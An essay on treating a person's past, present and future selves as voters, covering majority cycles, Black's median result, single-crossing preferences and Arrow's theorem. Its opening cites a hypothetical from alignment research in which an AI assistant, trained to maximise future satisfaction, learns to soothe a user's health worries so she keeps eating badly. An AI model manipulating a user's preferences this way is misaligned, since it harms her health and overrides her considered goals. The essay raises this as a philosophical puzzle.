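# One person's successive selves as voters: social choice theory applied within a single life

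## The problem: one life, several rankings

Social choice theory is the study of how a group whose members disagree can reach one decision. Some philosophers and economists apply it to a single person, reasoning that preferences change over time and that someone's earlier and later selves can disagree much as neighbours do. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better. She tells it to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to disregard those instructions and help her order fast food.

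The assistant cannot obey both instructions. If it refuses to place the order, it overrules what Alice wants now. If it places the order, it ignores an instruction she gave for exactly this situation. Carroll and colleagues then suppose that developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and that it learned in training that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice keeps eating badly and is truly content. "Final Alice" endorses what the assistant did, though "initial Alice" might have found it horrifying. Which of her preferences, or which combination of them, should the assistant have served?

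Developers who try to align an AI system with one person usually assume that the person's preferences stay fixed. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that it is unclear what alignment means once those preferences change or differ between contexts.

The difficulty also arises without a machine. *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) mentions a job with frequent travel, which may seem like luck at 20 and a burden at 40. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew came to the subject through his own decision about whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Pettigrew, 2018) proposes treating such decisions as group decisions, where the group consists of the person's past, present and possible future selves. Burri calls this the key move of Pettigrew's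 theory.

### Slices, orderings, profiles and rules

A time-slice, or self, is a person at one time, with the preferences they hold then. Each time-slice has an ordering, a complete and transitive ranking of the options, with ties allowed. "Complete" means that for any two options, the slice prefers one or is indifferent between them. "Transitive" means that if the slice ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, it also ranks x at least as high as z. A profile is a list giving one ordering for each time-slice. An aggregation rule turns each admissible profile, meaning each profile it must be able to handle, into one overall ranking or choice for the person.

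Suppose Alice must pick one meal plan for a whole year and cannot cancel it. (If she could eat salad in January and burgers in June, each slice would get its way and there would be nothing to vote on.) Her preferences run like this:

| Rank | Alice in January | Alice in June | Alice in December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | salads | burgers | soups |
| 2 | soups | soups | burgers |
| 3 | burgers | salads | salads |
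| 4 | no plan | no plan | no plan |

Each column is an ordering, and the three columns together are a profile. One aggregation rule is to copy January's column whatever the other two contain, which gives Alice salads. Copying June's column gives her burgers. Majority rule ranks x above y if more time-slices prefer x to y than prefer y to x. June and December prefer soups to salads, and January and December prefer soups to burgers, so soups win both comparisons two to one and Alice gets soups.

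Under the Pareto principle, if every time-slice strictly prefers x to y, the overall ranking puts x above y. In Alice's case, the principle ranks all three meal plans above having no plan. It doesn't rank the three plans against each other, because her time-slices disagree about the order of every pair.

An ordering leaves out how strongly a self prefers one option to another. Alice in January may dread burgers or merely like them a little less than soup, and her ranking would be the same either way. Pettigrew thinks this loss is serious enough that he would rather average numerical values than combine orderings, so he has to show that one can measure the values of different selves on a common scale.

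### Changed preferences, changed beliefs and competing motives

Only some of what people call a change of mind puts time-slices in conflict. One of Pettigrew's characters, Blandine, wanted for years to play in a band and valued the emotional side of life above everything. She has recently stopped valuing it and committed herself to particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join a band and a university offers her a place. Her preferences have changed without her discovering anything new about bands or physics. Her earlier and present selves could agree on every fact and still rank the two offers differently.

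Suppose instead that Alice orders the burger because she has read good evidence that her illness has nothing to do with diet. She still wants to be healthy, but has changed her belief about how to achieve it. A vote between her January and June selves would be an odd way to settle this. Pettigrew explains why in terms of fairness. Beliefs at different times all aim at the truth, so if the present self weighs the other selves' beliefs as evidence and acts on the result, no other self has a complaint. Values have no such common aim, at least on the view of value that Pettigrew adopts, and a present self who acts only on its own values gives the other selves no weight.

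Pettigrew uses a puzzle to show how differently beliefs behave. Ten people judge a series of hypotheses from the same evidence. Nine always agree and are always right, the tenth always dissents, and nobody can predict who the dissenter will be. If you are one of the ten and judge a hypothesis true, you should be 90% confident in it. You then ask one of the others at random. If that person disagrees with you, your confidence should fall to 50%, and if they agree, it should rise to 100%. Pettigrew suggests imagining that the other nine are your own future selves. You should then treat their opinions like readings from an instrument and weigh each by its reliability. Later opinions are not automatically better. Someone who has just swallowed magic mushrooms may know that in ten minutes they will be confident they are floating in outer space, but this gives them no reason to believe it now.

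Some philosophers would put Blandine's case under changed belief as well. They think there is one correct scale of value and people's preferences follow from their opinions about it, so Blandine has changed her opinion about how much music is worth. If they are right, time-slices have much less to vote about. Pettigrew accepts that there are some objective facts about value but finds this view far too strong, because it requires a fact about whether studying particle physics is better than playing in a band, and by how much. His objection seems right for choices like Blandine's, but less obviously so where the earlier preference was cruel or the later one came from deception. In those cases, the voting approach may count as a vote something closer to a mistake.

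Temptation is a different case. Alice in June may still rank salads above burgers but order the burger because she is tired and hungry. Economists often model temptation as a brief switch of preferences, which would make it a conflict between time-slices. Pettigrew objects that a person who had simply switched would feel no tension, whereas tempted people typically feel pulled in two directions. He compares two dying people. Bill, a lifelong and principled atheist, wants a priest in his last minutes out of terror. Brenda was an atheist until she found God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà*, just before the car crash that is killing her. Brenda's values have changed, but Bill's probably have not, so if he calls the priest he acts against a ranking he still holds. The objection has less force for someone who identifies preference with choice, since on that view whatever Bill does is what he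 prefers.

Alice's request for fast food could reflect a changed preference, a changed belief or a motive that is stronger than usual for one evening, and she might type the same words in all three cases. Carroll and colleagues' model does not separate these cases, because its definition of a person's "cognitive state" includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how they evaluate what the AI does. The difference matters for the voting approach because only a changed preference makes two time-slices rank the same options differently for reasons that no further evidence would remove.

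Most theorems in social choice theory concern separate people, and some of the early applications to one person concern motives that the person has all at once rather than successive selves. Vienneau (2010) lists a 1986 chapter by Steedman and Krause that applies Kenneth Arrow's theorem on voting to the individual. Its title mentions Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast at the same time. The proofs also apply to time-slices, since they use only the list of orderings and not the identity of whoever holds them. However, the conditions in the theorems need a new defence, because a demand that is reasonable among citizens may not be reasonable among the stages of one life.

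### How far a life resembles an electorate

A single life resembles an election in that there are several rankings but only one outcome. Blandine has one life, in which she will either take up her university place or not. The philosopher Brian Hedden goes further in *Time-Slice Rationality*, arguing that for purposes of rational evaluation, two time-slices of one person are related much as two separate people are. He starts from a physicist, Fickle Frank, who changes his favourite interpretation of quantum mechanics several times a day, and a conference whose members hold all of Frank's views at once. Frank looks irrational and the conference does not. Hedden argues that this is because the people at the conference have different evidence, while Frank's evidence stays the same all day, so the number of people involved doesn't explain the difference. His argument is about belief, and someone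 could accept it and still think that preferences should hold steady over a life. It also doesn't commit him to the metaphysical view that people literally have parts spread out in time. In MIT's *Using reason, again and again*, he speaks simply of "me now, me yesterday, me next year".

Ordinary moral thinking sometimes treats selves as separate too. Dietz (2018), in *Are My Temporal Parts Agents?*, retells Derek Parfit's story of a young Russian nobleman who signs away the estates he will inherit. Only his wife's consent can revoke the document, and he makes her promise never to give it. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks for her consent. She might reasonably think that the man now asking cannot release her from a promise she made to the younger one.

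The analogy between time-slices and voters is imperfect in several ways, most obviously because time-slices never meet. Dietz remarks that if you travelled back in time to visit your past self, the two of you could play a two-player card game. Without time travel, your past and present selves cannot play, bargain or persuade each other, as citizens can before they vote.

Only one slice can act or speak at a time. Pettigrew likens the present self to the chief executive of a corporation, a post that passes from each self to the next. The slice that collects the votes therefore also casts one and carries out the result, with nobody to check the count. Earlier slices cannot revise their ballots. January's Alice ranked the meal plans without knowing how June's Alice would feel, and if knowing would have softened her view, she cannot record that now. But earlier slices can shape later ones, which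 few voters can do to each other. Dietz counts this as an important difference between the parts of a person and the members of a group, because what someone does now causally affects what reasons their later selves will have.

Later slices may also never exist. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a person choosing a career has a present self and two possible future selves, only one of whom will exist. Pettigrew works out the group's verdict for each possible future and averages the verdicts by probability, weighting them equally if the person has no idea which future will come. This is sensible, but it needs more information than a profile contains, since orderings don't include probabilities. The method becomes harder to apply when the choice itself affects which future self comes to exist.

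### How many voters does a life contain?

A life has no electoral register to settle which of a person's selves get a vote. On the metaphysical view Dietz examines, a person has a temporal part for every period in which they exist, from momentary slices to longer parts such as an "October-part" or a "1990s-part", and these parts overlap. He doubts that momentary parts could be agents, since deliberation takes time, but that rules out only the very shortest parts.

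The length of time that counts as one voter can change the result. Suppose someone prefers a job with travel from age 20 to 33, a job near home from 34 to 45 while the children are young, and travel again from 46 to 49. The thirty years are divided into equal slices, and each slice casts one vote for the preference that fills most of its years. Travel wins 18 to 12 with one-year slices, but the job near home wins 2 to 1 with ten-year slices.

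| Length of each slice | Votes for travel | Votes for home | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 18 | 12 | travel |
| 5 years | 4 | 2 | travel |
| 10 years | 1 | 2 | home |
| 15 years | 1 | 1 | tie |

The person's preferences are the same in every row. If we count by decades, travel wins the twenties by ten years to zero but loses both the thirties and the forties by six years to four, so its extra years in the twenties don't help it. Politicians who draw electoral districts exploit the same arithmetic.

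One reply is to divide the life into very short slices, so that each preference's share of the votes approaches the share of time the person holds it, here 60% for travel. This is probably the least arbitrary of the simple answers, but it assumes that every year should count equally, including years in which the decision barely affects the person's life.

Another reply is to put the borders where the preferences change. That gives three slices and a win for travel by two to one, but the last four years now count as much as the first fourteen. Preferences also rarely change so abruptly. Parfit (1982) observes that we can imagine the connections between a person now and some future person holding to any degree. Hedden considers letting an earlier slice's beliefs bind a later one if the two are psychologically connected enough, but finds that any threshold would be arbitrary. The same seems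 true of any cut-off between one voter and the next.

Pettigrew lets the weight of each self depend partly on how closely it connects with the present one, for instance through shared memories and values, so a gradual change need not cause a sudden loss of influence. Burri notes that the theory puts no rational constraint on the weights except that they sum to one. Her example is Pettigrew's Fernando, who can irrevocably pledge a tenth of his pension to charity and knows that by retirement he will want the money for something else. He should sign the pledge if he gives more weight to his present self, but not if he gives more to his retired self, and the theory's requirements of rationality permit either weighting.

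## Majority voting among successive selves, from 1948

Majority rule gave Alice a clear answer because soups beat every other meal plan. In some lives, no option beats all the others. Suppose a 20-year-old woman must choose one of three professions for life. The professions differ only in their hours. A takes 60 hours a week, B takes 40 and C takes 20. Her working life will have three equal stages, and she knows how she will rank the professions in each.

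| Rank | Early self | Middle self | Late self |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A (60 hours) | B (40 hours) | C (20 hours) |
| 2 | B (40 hours) | C (20 hours) | A (60 hours) |
| 3 | C (20 hours) | A (60 hours) | B (40 hours) |

Her early self is ambitious. Her middle self wants a moderate week or, failing that, a short one. Her late self most wants plenty of free time, but thinks that if she can't have it she may as well throw herself into her work, so she ranks 40 hours last.

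The early and late selves prefer A to B, so A beats B by two votes to one. The early and middle selves prefer B to C, so B beats C two to one. But the middle and late selves prefer C to A, so C beats A, also two to one. The result is a majority cycle, in which no option beats all the others, even though each self's ranking is transitive. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, noticed the problem in 1785. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, call such cycles "the primary source of paradoxes in voting".

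Whichever profession she picks, two of her three selves would have preferred the same alternative. Voting in rounds doesn't help, because the option left out of the first round always wins. If she first compares A with B, A survives and then loses to C. If she starts with B and C, B survives and loses to A, and if she starts with A and C, C survives and loses to B. The early self makes the decision, so she can get her own favourite, A, by leaving it out of the first round, and she can truthfully report that A won its vote.

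Whether a cycle occurs can also depend on how finely a life is divided into selves. Suppose the early ranking lasts twice as long as each of the others and so gets two votes. Then A beats B three to one, B beats C three to one, and A ties with C, so nothing defeats A. The cycle would return if each ranking got one vote.

A cycle does no harm if a compromise option beats every option in it. Suppose there is also a profession D, with negotiable hours, which all three selves rank second. D beats each of A, B and C by two to one, so it wins even though A, B and C still form a cycle. Elkind and colleagues describe a general version of this, which Gabrielle Demange proved in 1982. If the options form a branching tree, and each voter likes options less the further they lie along any branch from that voter's favourite, then an odd number of voters always have an option that beats every other.

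If each of three selves were equally likely to hold any of the six strict rankings of three options, independently of the others, 12 of the 216 possible profiles would contain a cycle, or one in eighteen. Real preferences don't form that way, and Elkind and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections. Successive selves are even less independent than citizens, since each develops from the one before. It therefore makes more sense to ask which patterns of change can produce a cycle than how often to expect one.

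### Black's median result

The economist Duncan Black identified one safe pattern in 1948. Vlek (2009) explains in *Duncan Black* that Black was studying committees that vote on motions, and wanted to find the motion that could defeat every other by a simple majority. He had in mind choices of a quantity, such as the legal school-leaving age.

In such choices, preferences are often single-peaked. The options lie on one line, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their favourite in either direction. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if this politician's second choice were 70% and the third 40%. The late self in the table also has preferences that are not single-peaked, because she ranks both 20 and 60 hours above 40.

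Suppose a person's ideal working week is 60 hours in the first decade of working life, then 55, 40, 30 and 20 in the following decades. Each decade's self has single-peaked preferences, and the selves must settle on one figure for the whole career by majority vote. Forty hours wins. Against 55, it gets the votes of the selves who want 40, 30 and 20, because 55 is further above each of their ideals. Against either 30 or 20, it gets the votes of the selves who want 60, 55 and 40. Against 60, it gets at least three votes, and the self who wants 55 could vote either way because 40 and 60 lie on opposite sides of that self's ideal.

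The general proof follows the same steps. An odd number of selves are lined up by their favourite options, and m is the middle self's favourite. Every self whose favourite is at m or below prefers m to any option above it, and these selves are more than half. Similarly, the selves whose favourites are at m or above form a majority for m against any option below it. So m, the median favourite, beats every other option.

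The middle self in this proof is the one with the middle ideal, and need not be the middle-aged self. In the example they are the same self only because the ideal week gets shorter every decade. If the five decades had favoured 30, 60, 20, 55 and 40 hours, 40 would still win, but it would be the ideal of the last decade.

Black's result also doesn't depend on how extreme a self's ideal is. If the first self wanted 80 hours instead of 60, the average of the five ideals would rise from 41 hours to 45, but the median would stay at 40. That protects the other selves from one fanatical phase, and a self gains nothing by exaggerating its ideal. But like any rule based on orderings, majority voting doesn't reflect how much each self cares.

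A vote among an even number of selves may end in a tie. If a sixth decade with an ideal of 10 hours is added, the two middle ideals are 40 and 30 hours, and no figure from 30 to 40 loses to any other. In a committee, as Vlek notes, the chair would have to settle the tie, and in a single life that task falls to the present self.

Single-peaked preferences also rule out cycles lower in the ranking if the number of selves is odd and their rankings are strict. Elkind and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose three options form a cycle, and call the one in the middle of the line Y. Y must lose to one of the other two, say X, and X must lose to the third option, Z. One majority therefore prefers X to Y, and another prefers Z to X. Any two majorities of the same electorate overlap, so at least one self prefers Z to X and X to Y. That self ranks Y below the options on both sides of it, which single-peaked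 preferences don't allow.

The resulting majority ranking may still be one the person never holds. In this example, adapted from Elkind and colleagues, three selves have single-peaked preferences over four working weeks.

| Rank | Early self | Middle self | Late self | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| 2 | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 20 |

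The middle self gets her first choice, as Black's result requires. But she prefers 20 hours to 60, and the majority disagrees. If the 30-hour and 40-hour jobs became unavailable, the vote would put her in the 60-hour job, which she likes least.

### Preferences that drift in one direction

In some lives, one self's entire ranking matches the majority's. Rothstein (1991), in *Representative Voter Theorems*, calls such a voter a representative voter, points out that the median voter is not always one, and studies a condition that guarantees one exists. Gans and Smart (1996), in *Majority voting with single-crossing preferences*, later showed that several conditions economists had placed on voters' preferences either implied or were equivalent to a general "single-crossing" condition.

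Applied to a life, the condition is that a person's ranking of any two options reverses at most once. A person may switch from preferring the city to preferring the village, but may not switch back. Different pairs may reverse at different ages. The five decades in this table meet the condition.

| Rank | 1st decade | 2nd decade | 3rd decade | 4th decade | 5th decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
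| 2 | 40 hours | 60 hours | 20 hours | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 3 | 20 hours | 20 hours | 60 hours | 60 hours | 60 hours |

The person ranks 60 hours below 40 after the first decade and below 20 after the second, and ranks 40 below 20 after the third. The majority prefers 40 hours to 60 by four votes to one, 40 to 20 by three to two, and 20 to 60 by three to two. The majority ranking is therefore 40, 20, 60, the same as the third decade's.

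To see why this always happens, number the selves from 1 to n in order of time. Assume that n is odd and every ranking is strict. Let k be the middle self, so that n = 2k − 1, and let x and y be any two options such that self k prefers x to y.

1. The first and last selves cannot both prefer y to x. If they did, the ranking would have to reverse once between self 1 and self k, and again between self k and self n.
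2. So at least one of them agrees with self k. Suppose it is self 1.
3. Then every self between 1 and k also prefers x to y, because a dissenter among them would mean that the ranking reversed and then reversed back.
4. Selves 1 to k therefore all prefer x to y. They number k out of 2k − 1, which is a majority.

If the last self agrees with self k, the same reasoning applies to selves k to n, who also number k. Since x and y could be any two options, the majority agrees with the middle self in every comparison. The majority ranking is therefore the middle self's ranking, which has no cycles.

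The preferences of the woman choosing between professions A, B and C break the condition. Her early self prefers A to B, her middle self prefers B to A, and her late self prefers A to B again. Reordering the selves wouldn't help. If the early self is placed between the other two, the preference between A and C reverses twice, and if the late self is placed there, the preference between B and C reverses twice.

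Economists usually expect single-crossing preferences when one quantity, such as income, explains why voters differ. Age could play this role. If each year makes free time a little more valuable to someone compared with pay, then once they prefer the shorter of two working weeks, they will go on preferring it. Caring for children is different, because the demands come and then go. The person described earlier, who gives up travel for the children's sake and later wants it again, has reversed twice. Two options can't form a cycle, but once there is a third, the proof no longer rules out a cycle for that person.

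The condition is very restrictive when there are many options. Five options make ten pairs, and each pair can reverse only once, so a person can hold at most eleven of the 120 possible strict rankings over a lifetime. Single-peaked preferences on a fixed line allow sixteen rankings, and the person can move among them in any order and as often as they like.

This freedom of movement is the main difference between the two conditions. Someone whose ideal week goes from 60 hours to 20 and back to 60 can have single-peaked preferences throughout, though the ranking of 60 and 20 reverses twice. Conversely, a person's preferences can drift steadily without being single-peaked on any line. Suppose the early self ranks the city first, then the suburb, then the village. The middle self ranks the village first, then the city, then the suburb, and the late self ranks the village first, then the suburb,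 then the city. No pair reverses more than once, so the majority ranking is the middle self's. Yet each place comes last for some self, and with single-peaked preferences only the two end points of the line can come last.

If a life is divided into an odd number of slices and its preferences drift in a single-crossing way, the majority ranking is the same as the middle self's ranking. The self at the midpoint therefore decides every vote. A person of 20 who will live to 70 should defer to the self at 45, but one who will live to 90 should defer to the self at 55, and nobody knows at 20 how long they will live. Deferring to the middle self is at least better justified than deferring on seniority alone, because most of the person's selves agree with the middle one in each comparison.

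### Options that differ in several ways

Professions usually differ in pay, location and interest as well as hours. When options differ along two or more dimensions, majority voting can again produce cycles, even if every self has very regular preferences.

The options can be drawn as points on a graph, with hours of work on one axis and distance from the family on the other. Each self has an ideal point and prefers options closer to it. In this example, options A, B and C are the corners of an equilateral triangle. The early self's ideal point is a third of the way from A to B, the middle self's is a third of the way from B to C, and the late self's is a third of the way from C to A. Their rankings are therefore ABC, BCA and CAB, which produce the original cycle.

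A compromise inside the triangle doesn't solve the problem. If an option lies off the straight line through two selves' ideals, moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both ideals, so those two selves prefer the new option and outvote the third. An unbeatable option would have to lie on all three such lines, which is impossible unless the three ideals fall on a single line. Every option on the map therefore loses to some other option.

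Jackson and Yariv (2012) credit Charles Plott and Richard McKelvey with establishing that majority voting over several dimensions leads to cycles when preferences are diverse enough, and they go on to study options that are streams of consumption over time. *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey 1979) showed that, under fairly weak assumptions, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any option to almost any other, even one that every voter likes less than some available alternative. Someone who controlled the order of the votes could therefore steer the electorate to almost any outcome, and among successive selves the present self has that control.

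A life may fit McKelvey's assumptions less well than a legislature does. He assumes that no two voters' preferences coincide even over a small region of the options, but someone may well want exactly the same things at 43 and at 44. If more than half of the selves share one set of preferences, they form a permanent majority, so their favourite beats every other option and no cycle can occur. The theorem seems to matter most for people whose priorities keep changing in several respects at once.

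Another remedy is to require more than a bare majority. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, found conditions under which the mean voter's favourite option cannot lose if a challenger needs 64% of the vote. This threshold does not prevent the triangle, where each challenger gets two votes out of three, or about 67%. With five selves, a challenger would need four votes instead of three. The drawback is that an option may stay in place even when most selves want to replace it.

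### Looking for cycles in one person's choices

Experimental work on cycles within one person began by treating the person's criteria as the voters, not their successive selves. The mathematician Kenneth May asked people to choose between hypothetical marriage partners, two at a time. The partners differed in intelligence, looks and wealth, and each fell short in exactly one of these. According to *Pairwise preferences in the stable marriage problem* (2018), a significant portion of the participants made cyclic choices, and they all followed the same cycle.

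May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, explained such circles by people's use of several criteria at once. Suppose three candidates rank ABC on intelligence, BCA on looks and CAB on wealth. Someone who always picks the candidate who is better on two of the three criteria will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The arithmetic is the same as for the three selves and their professions, but in May's case attributes take the place of voters, and they all apply at the same moment. His experiment is evidence that one person can choose in a circle, but not that the person's preferences change.

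Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter*, find the same structure in choices between risky prospects and conclude that choosing in a circle can be justified. It is less clear whether people often do so. In a later experiment, *Transitive Mate Preferences*, participants chose repeatedly between potential partners for both short and long relationships. Four models with transitive preferences all explained the choices better than four that allowed intransitive ones.

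In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober suspect that many reported preference cycles arise because preferences vary over time. In their example, a student named Jim meets his adviser three times a week and lets her choose between two places on campus. Over 30 offers of each pair, she picks the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She always picks the place closer to the room where she has just taught, though her choices look irrational to Jim. Her ranking, from first to last, is alumni centre, library, coffee shop on Mondays; library, coffee shop, alumni centre on Wednesdays; and coffee shop, alumni centre, library on Fridays.

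So the adviser's three weekday selves form an electorate with a majority cycle, though her ranking on any given day is transitive. She doesn't need to hold a vote, because she can meet Jim in a different place each day. Psychologists who infer someone's "true" preference from the option they choose most often are unintentionally holding a vote among that person's successive selves. In a 1969 experiment, Amos Tversky showed each participant all ten pairs from a set of five gambles, 20 times per pair, with other choices in between. He counted one gamble as preferred to another if the participant chose it more than half the time. If preferences defined this way formed a cycle, the participant could have had cyclic preferences, or only different transitive preferences on different occasions.

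Regenwetter and colleagues offer a test that can sometimes separate these explanations. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. If they have a transitive ranking on every occasion, then B ranks above A on at most 10% of occasions, and C above B on at most 10%. On the remaining 80% or more the ranking must be ABC, so they should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. In general, if P(xy) is the share of occasions on which the person chooses x over y, then

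P(xy) + P(yz) − P(xz) ≤ 1.

For Jim's adviser, the left-hand side is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. Another student's adviser chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. The sum is now 1.1, so no mixture of transitive rankings can produce her choices, even though they look much more orderly than those of Jim's adviser.

When Regenwetter and colleagues applied this test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies of people and animals, they found violations only about as often as chance would produce them. They also object to measuring intransitivity by counting circles, a practice they attribute to May among others. If the numbers 0 to 101 are ranked from largest to smallest, reversing only the pair 0 and 2 creates one circle of three, but reversing only 0 and 101 creates a hundred such circles. Their results make it more plausible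 that the people in these experiments had changing preferences than circular ones. But passing the test doesn't prove that someone had any ranking at all, because a person who chose by tossing a coin would pick each option half the time and pass comfortably.

In *Consensus with oneself*, Regenwetter and Popova (2011) had individuals choose repeatedly between the same pairs of options in a laboratory and treated each person's choices as the votes of an electorate. They looked for majority cycles and for disagreements between majority voting and the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in every ranking. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none.

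Majority voting and the Borda count can pick different winners even when there is no cycle. Suppose a person ranks the options ABC on three occasions and BCA on two. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, but under the Borda count A gets six points and B gets seven, because B never comes last. An analyst's answer to what this person wants "on the whole" therefore depends on the rule. In the cycle of ABC, BCA and CAB, every option gets three Borda points, so all three tie.

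Regenwetter and Popova observe that repeated choices between the same two options often fluctuate dramatically over very short periods. This counts against treating a person as having one fixed ranking, even for an afternoon, but it is much weaker evidence about how preferences change over a life. A participant who switches between two gambles within an hour may be nearly indifferent, may have stopped paying attention, or may have noticed a different feature the second time. None of these resembles Blandine losing her love of music. Laboratory fluctuations can also reverse many times, whereas single-crossing drift concerns changes that happen once and last.

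Researchers could test for such drift by asking the same people to rank the same options at, say, 25, 45 and 65. They would need at least three options, because two cannot form a cycle. They would also need complete rankings, because choice frequencies alone often fit many different mixtures of rankings. Finally, they would have to check that the options still meant the same thing to people decades later. A 60-hour week may be a different prospect at 65 than at 25, so an apparent reversal could come from a change in the job or the person's health.

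## Arrow's theorem applied to one person, from 1951

The woman choosing between professions A, B and C ran into a cycle because she used majority rule. Another rule might have worked better. Earlier writers, including Condorcet and Black, had studied the properties of particular rules. The economist Kenneth Arrow, then a graduate student, instead listed some properties that any reasonable rule should have, and in 1951 he published a proof that no rule has them all.

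### The conditions with time-slices as voters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives Arrow's conditions in the form that is now standard. Applied to one life, they are:

1. Unrestricted domain: the aggregation rule gives a result for every possible profile.
2. Ordering: the result is always complete and transitive.
3. The Pareto principle: the result respects every strict preference that all the time-slices share.
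4. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall ranking of x and y depends only on how the time-slices rank x and y.
5. No dictator: there is no time-slice whose strict preferences always become the overall ranking, whatever the other slices prefer.

Arrow's theorem is that if there are three or more options and finitely many time-slices, no aggregation rule meets all five conditions.

Each of the rules described so far breaks at least one of Arrow's conditions. Copying Alice's January ranking makes January a dictator. Majority rule can produce a cycle, which is not an ordering, and Black's result rules out cycles only for single-peaked profiles. The Borda count breaks independence. Suppose three selves rank three options ABC and two rank them BCA. B then beats A by seven points to six. If the last two selves change their ranking to BAC, A beats B by eight points to seven, although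 no self has changed its mind about A and B. With only two options, majority rule meets every condition, because a cycle requires at least three options.

### Why no rule meets all five

In the proof, a group of selves is called decisive over x against y if the overall ranking puts x above y whenever everyone in the group prefers x to y, whatever the other selves prefer. In a life with a young, a middle and an old self, the three together are decisive over every pair of options by the Pareto principle. The proof shrinks this group until one self is decisive over every pair on its own, which makes that self a dictator.

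The first part shows that a self who can decide one pair of options can decide every pair. Suppose the young self prefers A to B and gets its way even when the other two selves both prefer B. Now let the young self rank A first, B second and C third, and let the other two put B first and rank A and C however they like.

1. The overall ranking puts A above B, by supposition.
2. It puts B above C, because all three selves prefer B to C.
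3. It therefore puts A above C, by transitivity.
4. By independence, only the selves' rankings of A and C can matter to this result. The young self prefers A to C, and the other two may rank them either way, so the young self is decisive over A against C.

If the young self ranks C first, A second and B last, and the other two selves put A last, similar steps make the young self decisive for C over B. Repeating these two moves makes it decisive over every pair, and the moves also work for a group.

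This part of the proof shows that if the old self can overrule the other two on one pair of options, such as two ways of spending retirement, it can overrule them on every pair. This rules out a compromise in which each self has the final say on the matters closest to it.

The second part shows that a decisive group of two or more selves always contains a smaller decisive group. Suppose the young and middle selves together are decisive over every pair, and the three selves have the rankings that produced the original cycle, with the young self ranking ABC, the middle self BCA and the old self CAB. The young and middle selves both prefer B to C, so the overall ranking puts B above C. It must also place A relative to B and C.

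- If it puts A above C, the young self has won alone, because the other two prefer C to A. By the first part of the proof, the young self is decisive over every pair.
- If it doesn't put A above C, then C is at least level with A. Since B is above C, B is also above A. Only the middle self prefers B to A, so the middle self is decisive over every pair.

Either way, one self is a dictator. The earlier step, from three selves to a smaller group, follows by the same reasoning if the young and middle selves both rank ABC and the old self ranks BCA.

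With finitely many selves, the shrinking must end with one. If a life contained a separate self for every instant, the shrinking might never end, and Arrow's conditions would no longer guarantee a dictator. But *Aggregating extended preferences* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) describes a result for infinite populations in which, under certain assumptions, groups as small as you like can still settle the overall ranking whenever their members agree. In a life, such a group might be scattered instants adding up to less than a minute.

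### From societies to individuals

Arrow wrote about societies, but his proof doesn't depend on who or what holds the rankings. Schwartz (1970), in *On the possibility of rational policy evaluation*, interpreted the problem as one of individual as well as collective decision-making. The best-known application to a single person is the 1986 chapter on Faust by Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause, in which the voters are the different points of view from which one person can look at a choice. Vienneau (2010), in *Faustian Agents*, explains that someone who ranks outcomes on several dimensions, with no common measure between them, generally has no single overall ranking as a result. Krause later called a person's method of choosing among such rankings their "character". Two people with the same conflicting rankings could then act differently because they differ in character.

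Gaertner (2018), in *Kenneth Arrow’s impossibility theorem*, found the same structure in debates about how scientists choose between theories and how engineers choose between designs. Some engineers replied that the theorem doesn't concern them, because nearly all engineering requirements are simple: less is better, more is better, or closer to a target is better. Gaertner's counterexample has four designs, a to d, in order of increasing power. From best to worst, they rank abcd by weight, cbda by ratio of power to weight, and dabc by cost. Each criterion gives a consistent order, yet a beats b on two of the three criteria, b beats d on two, and d beats a on two.

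Kavka (1991), in *Is Individual Choice Less Problematic than Collective Choice?*, disputed the common assumption that individual choice is the easier subject because a person's choices reveal one set of underlying preferences. A person made up of several voters may have no such set to reveal. Susan Hurley, by contrast, had argued in 1985 that Arrow's conditions don't fit the individual case. In Binder's summary (*Plural identities and preference formation*, 2014), she objected that the conditions conflict with the principle that value judgements about options depend on what the options are like.

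Suppose one of a person's values is kindness, which favours visiting a sick neighbour over going fishing because of what each involves. Arrow's first condition requires a rule that can also handle the profile in which kindness favours going fishing, with both options unchanged, but that profile makes no sense. Hurley's objection therefore seems strong against treating values as voters. It has much less force against treating time-slices as voters, because a person can want to go fishing at 20 and not at 60 even though fishing is the same.

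Pettigrew applies Arrow's conditions to a person's successive selves. He accepts that no single self should always decide, whether the present self or the person's best self "at the pinnacle of my cognitive and moral life". He rejects independence, for reasons to do with strength of preference.

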